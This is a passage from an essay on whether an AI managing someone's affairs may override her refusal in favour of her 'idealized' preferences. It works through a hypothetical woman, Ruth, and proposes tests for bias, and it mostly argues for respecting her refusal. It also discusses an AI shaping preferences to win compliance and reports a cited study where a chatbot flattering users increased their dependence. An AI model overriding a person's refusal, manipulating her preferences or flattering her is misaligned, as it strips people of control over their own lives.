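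The word "always" may also lead people to reason that an arrangement that has lasted so long must work, so every group should read the same account of how well it has done elsewhere. People in the stop group can also judge the arrangement by their own lives. A woman with debts and a job she hates may decide that her idealized self has been doing badly, while a contented one may decide the opposite. Researchers could ask about life satisfaction first and compare people who gave similar answers. They could instead ask people to choose for a stranger, but people may not choose for strangers as they would for themselves.

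Participants who learn that an AI has been secretly steering them may vote to stop because they are angry about the deception, which would spoil the comparison in the other direction. A better scenario would describe a public arrangement that everyone has known about since childhood, like compulsory schooling.

The hardest problem is that living under the arrangement could change what a person wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through interaction. Measuring how well a system satisfies preferences therefore can't show whether it respects people's agency or wins their compliance by shaping what they want. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a personal issue with a chatbot over eight messages, and one version had instructions to treat the user as being in the right. That version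 made people less inclined to act for others' benefit and more dependent. Twenty years under an AI that arranges one's affairs could change a person much more than this brief contact did.

Bostrom and Ord considered a similar worry about their poisoned-water case, that people might have got used to the idea of the therapy by the time the poison vanished. They thought this effect was too small to matter. It can't be small here, because getting used to not deciding is one of the most likely results of not deciding. An imaginary arrangement avoids the problem because nobody has lived under it, but people may be much less attached to a status quo they have only read about.

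### The nearest existing studies

Nobody seems to have run this experiment. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) is probably the closest. In that study, 594 Americans read about a college where either admissions officers or algorithms conventionally reviewed applications. They then read that one of the two had missed 16 of 30 former applicants who had gone on to fail, and chose which the state should use in future.

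| Who made the mistakes | Chose algorithms where officers were the convention | Chose algorithms where algorithms were the convention |
|---|---|---|
| An officer | 45% | 82% |
| An algorithm | 11% | 19% |

So people's reluctance to let algorithms decide depends partly on whether algorithms already make the decision. The convention mattered much less to people who had just read about an algorithm's mistakes. A second scenario, in which 605 people considered quality checks on loudspeakers, showed the same pattern, but the shift in the lower row was larger, from 6% to 31%.

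But the participants were judging how to treat applicants and loudspeakers, not themselves. Tariq and colleagues also described the conventional method as ten years old, used by 85% of the industry and essential to the system. Those are reasonable grounds for keeping it, so the result mixes bias with a response to evidence.

Other researchers have asked people about something close to idealization, but only as a proposal. *Reflection mechanisms as an alignment target*, the last of three related surveys, asked 1,000 Americans what instructions a very capable AI should have. One option was to do what the AI believes its users would do "if they had a very long time to think about it". Options that involved reflection generally did better than those that didn't, and letting the company choose did very badly. People evidently don't object to the idea in the abstract, but that option didn't mention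 the AI overriding what a user had told it.

In the middle survey of the series, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe found that people agreed much less with procedures for settling moral disputes when the decision-makers were wise, well-meaning AIs than when they were equally wise, well-meaning humans. The idealization experiment therefore needs a version with a human trustee to distinguish dislike of idealization from dislike of AI.

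Medicine offers a more distant comparison. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people experienced in making decisions for patients who couldn't decide for themselves. Twenty-one supported software that predicts what the patient would want, but a major theme was that surrogates should determine how the decisions are made. Ruth could likewise want a prediction without giving up control.

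### Three tests for one person

Even a perfect version of the experiment would show only how common the bias is, not whether Ruth has it, because she can't be in two groups at once. She can imagine having grown up under the arrangement and say whether she would end it, and Bostrom and Ord allow individuals to use reversal on decisions about their own lives. But her answer would be a guess, and she might see what the question was for. Three other tests can supplement this one, and none of them makes the idealized Ruth the sole judge.

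One test is to explain the reasons for accepting to Ruth and see whether she withdraws her refusal. The AI could do the explaining, but somebody with no stake in the answer would be better. This is the short-distance case, where the actual person agrees once she understands. If Ruth does agree, her refusal probably rested on a misunderstanding, unless the explainer could have talked her into anything. To check for that, the explainer can present a bad offer just as skilfully and see whether she accepts that too.

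If she still refuses, she may have a good reason, or she may just be immovable. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, the first survey in the series of the same name, found that a substantial fraction of people said their moral beliefs wouldn't change even if they changed their minds about relevant facts, such as whether a fetus is conscious. The test is also limited to what she can follow, and what she will accept after an explanation depends on what is already familiar to her. Yudkowsky suspected that if people routinely modified themselves, we would count Fred's regret over his plan to kill Steve as short-distance, as plain as his regret over the empty box.

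With Ruth's permission, the AI can work out what she would say under several idealization procedures. One gives her more facts, another gives her more time to think, and another makes her as brave as she wishes she were. At least one should leave all her attachments alone. If she stops refusing under every procedure, one designer's choice of what to remove can't explain the result, as it could with Willing Ruth.

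*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) gives a reason to vary the list of procedures widely. Theorists usually define idealized preferences as those a person would have with full information, no pressure and time to reflect. But these conditions are themselves preferences about preferences, and some people feel that their true wishes emerge in more emotional moments. If every procedure on the list made Ruth calmer, the list would overlook this possibility, and agreement among the procedures would be much weaker evidence than it seemed.

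A sound refusal can also disappear under every procedure that adds knowledge, as with the person at the frozen lake. So one procedure should leave Ruth as unable to check the AI's work as she is now. If she refuses to be modelled at all, nobody can run this test without going against her refusal, so only the other tests can be used.

One test is to ask Ruth, before she hears of the offer, which of her traits she counts as faults. People can disown some of their desires, as when a person has racist instincts and wishes he didn't. If fear drives Ruth's refusal and she has long wished to be less fearful, the critic can call the refusal biased by her own standard. If she refuses out of an attachment to running her own affairs that she is glad to have, the critic needs another argument.

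Ruth should answer before the offer is made, because afterward she could adjust her answer to protect her refusal. Even then, the test doesn't reveal which trait is at work, since she may attribute her refusal to independence when she is really frightened. The AI can look for the cause by changing the offer. If she fears losing her house, a guarantee that she will keep it should make a difference. Her approval of a trait also doesn't prove that it is harmless, because people can come to approve of habits that a hard life has forced on them.

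### Ruth's refusal, tested twice

Suppose first that Ruth says she doesn't want a machine running her life, but can't explain much further. Months earlier, she told her sister that she panics over anything official. She leaves letters from the bank unopened, has lost a year's interest that way, and calls this cowardice.

When Ruth imagines a village where the arrangement has always existed, with the same house and the same friends, she says she would keep it. Then her sister goes through the offer with her. Ruth had thought that the AI could sell her house and that she could never cancel. She hadn't read far enough to see that the offer covers only her savings and paperwork, and that she can end it with a phone call. She changes her mind. But she turns down a second offer, which her sister explains just as warmly, because she couldn't cancel it. With her permission, the AI then tries its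 procedures, and her refusal of the first offer disappears under all of them, including the one that leaves her attachments unchanged and the one that leaves her unable to check its work.

All four tests indicate that her refusal was biased, and that it came from ignorance, a fear she disowns, and perhaps some status quo bias. Nobody needs to override her, because she has withdrawn the refusal herself. The other results are still useful because they make it less likely that she withdrew it only because her sister talked her into it.

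Suppose instead that the AI would manage everything and that Ruth couldn't reject its individual decisions. Months earlier, she said she was stubborn about doing things for herself and wouldn't want to be otherwise. She says she would end such an arrangement even if she had grown up with it, if she could keep her house and friends. After a full explanation, she accepts that the AI would manage her money better than she does, but she still refuses. Her refusal survives more facts, time and courage when her attachments stay as they are. It disappears only under a procedure that removes her wish to run her own life, and that disappearance is no better evidence than Willing Ruth's consent.

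The tests revealed no error that explains Ruth's refusal and no trait behind it that she would like to lose, so the refusal stands. She may still end up poorer for it, and her sister may reasonably think she is being foolish.

### When the results conflict

Real cases will often give mixed results. Siding with the majority of the tests would be a poor way to decide, because the tests detect different things and the pattern of results usually suggests a cause.

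Suppose Ruth would keep whichever arrangement she already had, and she counts her attachment to familiar things as a virtue. Someone should tell her that she favours the status quo. But the attachment isn't a mistake by her own standards, so her refusal to be idealized should stand.

Or suppose she accepts idealization after the explanation, but her refusal survives every idealization procedure. Then something other than the facts in the explanation probably persuaded her. The AI should tell her about the conflict and wait, and she should talk it over with people who have no stake in her decision.

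The hardest case is when every other test indicates bias and Ruth still says no. She is ashamed of the fear, she would have kept the arrangement if she had grown up with it, and her refusal disappears under every procedure, but no explanation moves her. Yudkowsky's remarks support both discounting her refusal and heeding it. He gave less weight to opposition that contradicts itself when combining people's wishes, and a refusal that comes from a fear Ruth wants to be rid of arguably does. But he also thought the system should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'"

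The second remark seems the better guide for Ruth, because if the AI is wrong to respect her refusal, it can ask again in a month. If it is wrong to override her, she may lose things that it can't give back. She may also stop wanting them back, in which case nobody would discover the mistake. The AI should tell her plainly that it thinks she is refusing out of fear, and then do as she says.

Waiting can also do harm. If Ruth must claim a pension by March or lose it, respecting her by only asking again every month could mean she misses the deadline. The AI can ask for permission to make that one claim, which she can check and which commits her to nothing else. If she refuses even that after hearing what she stands to lose, the decision is still hers.
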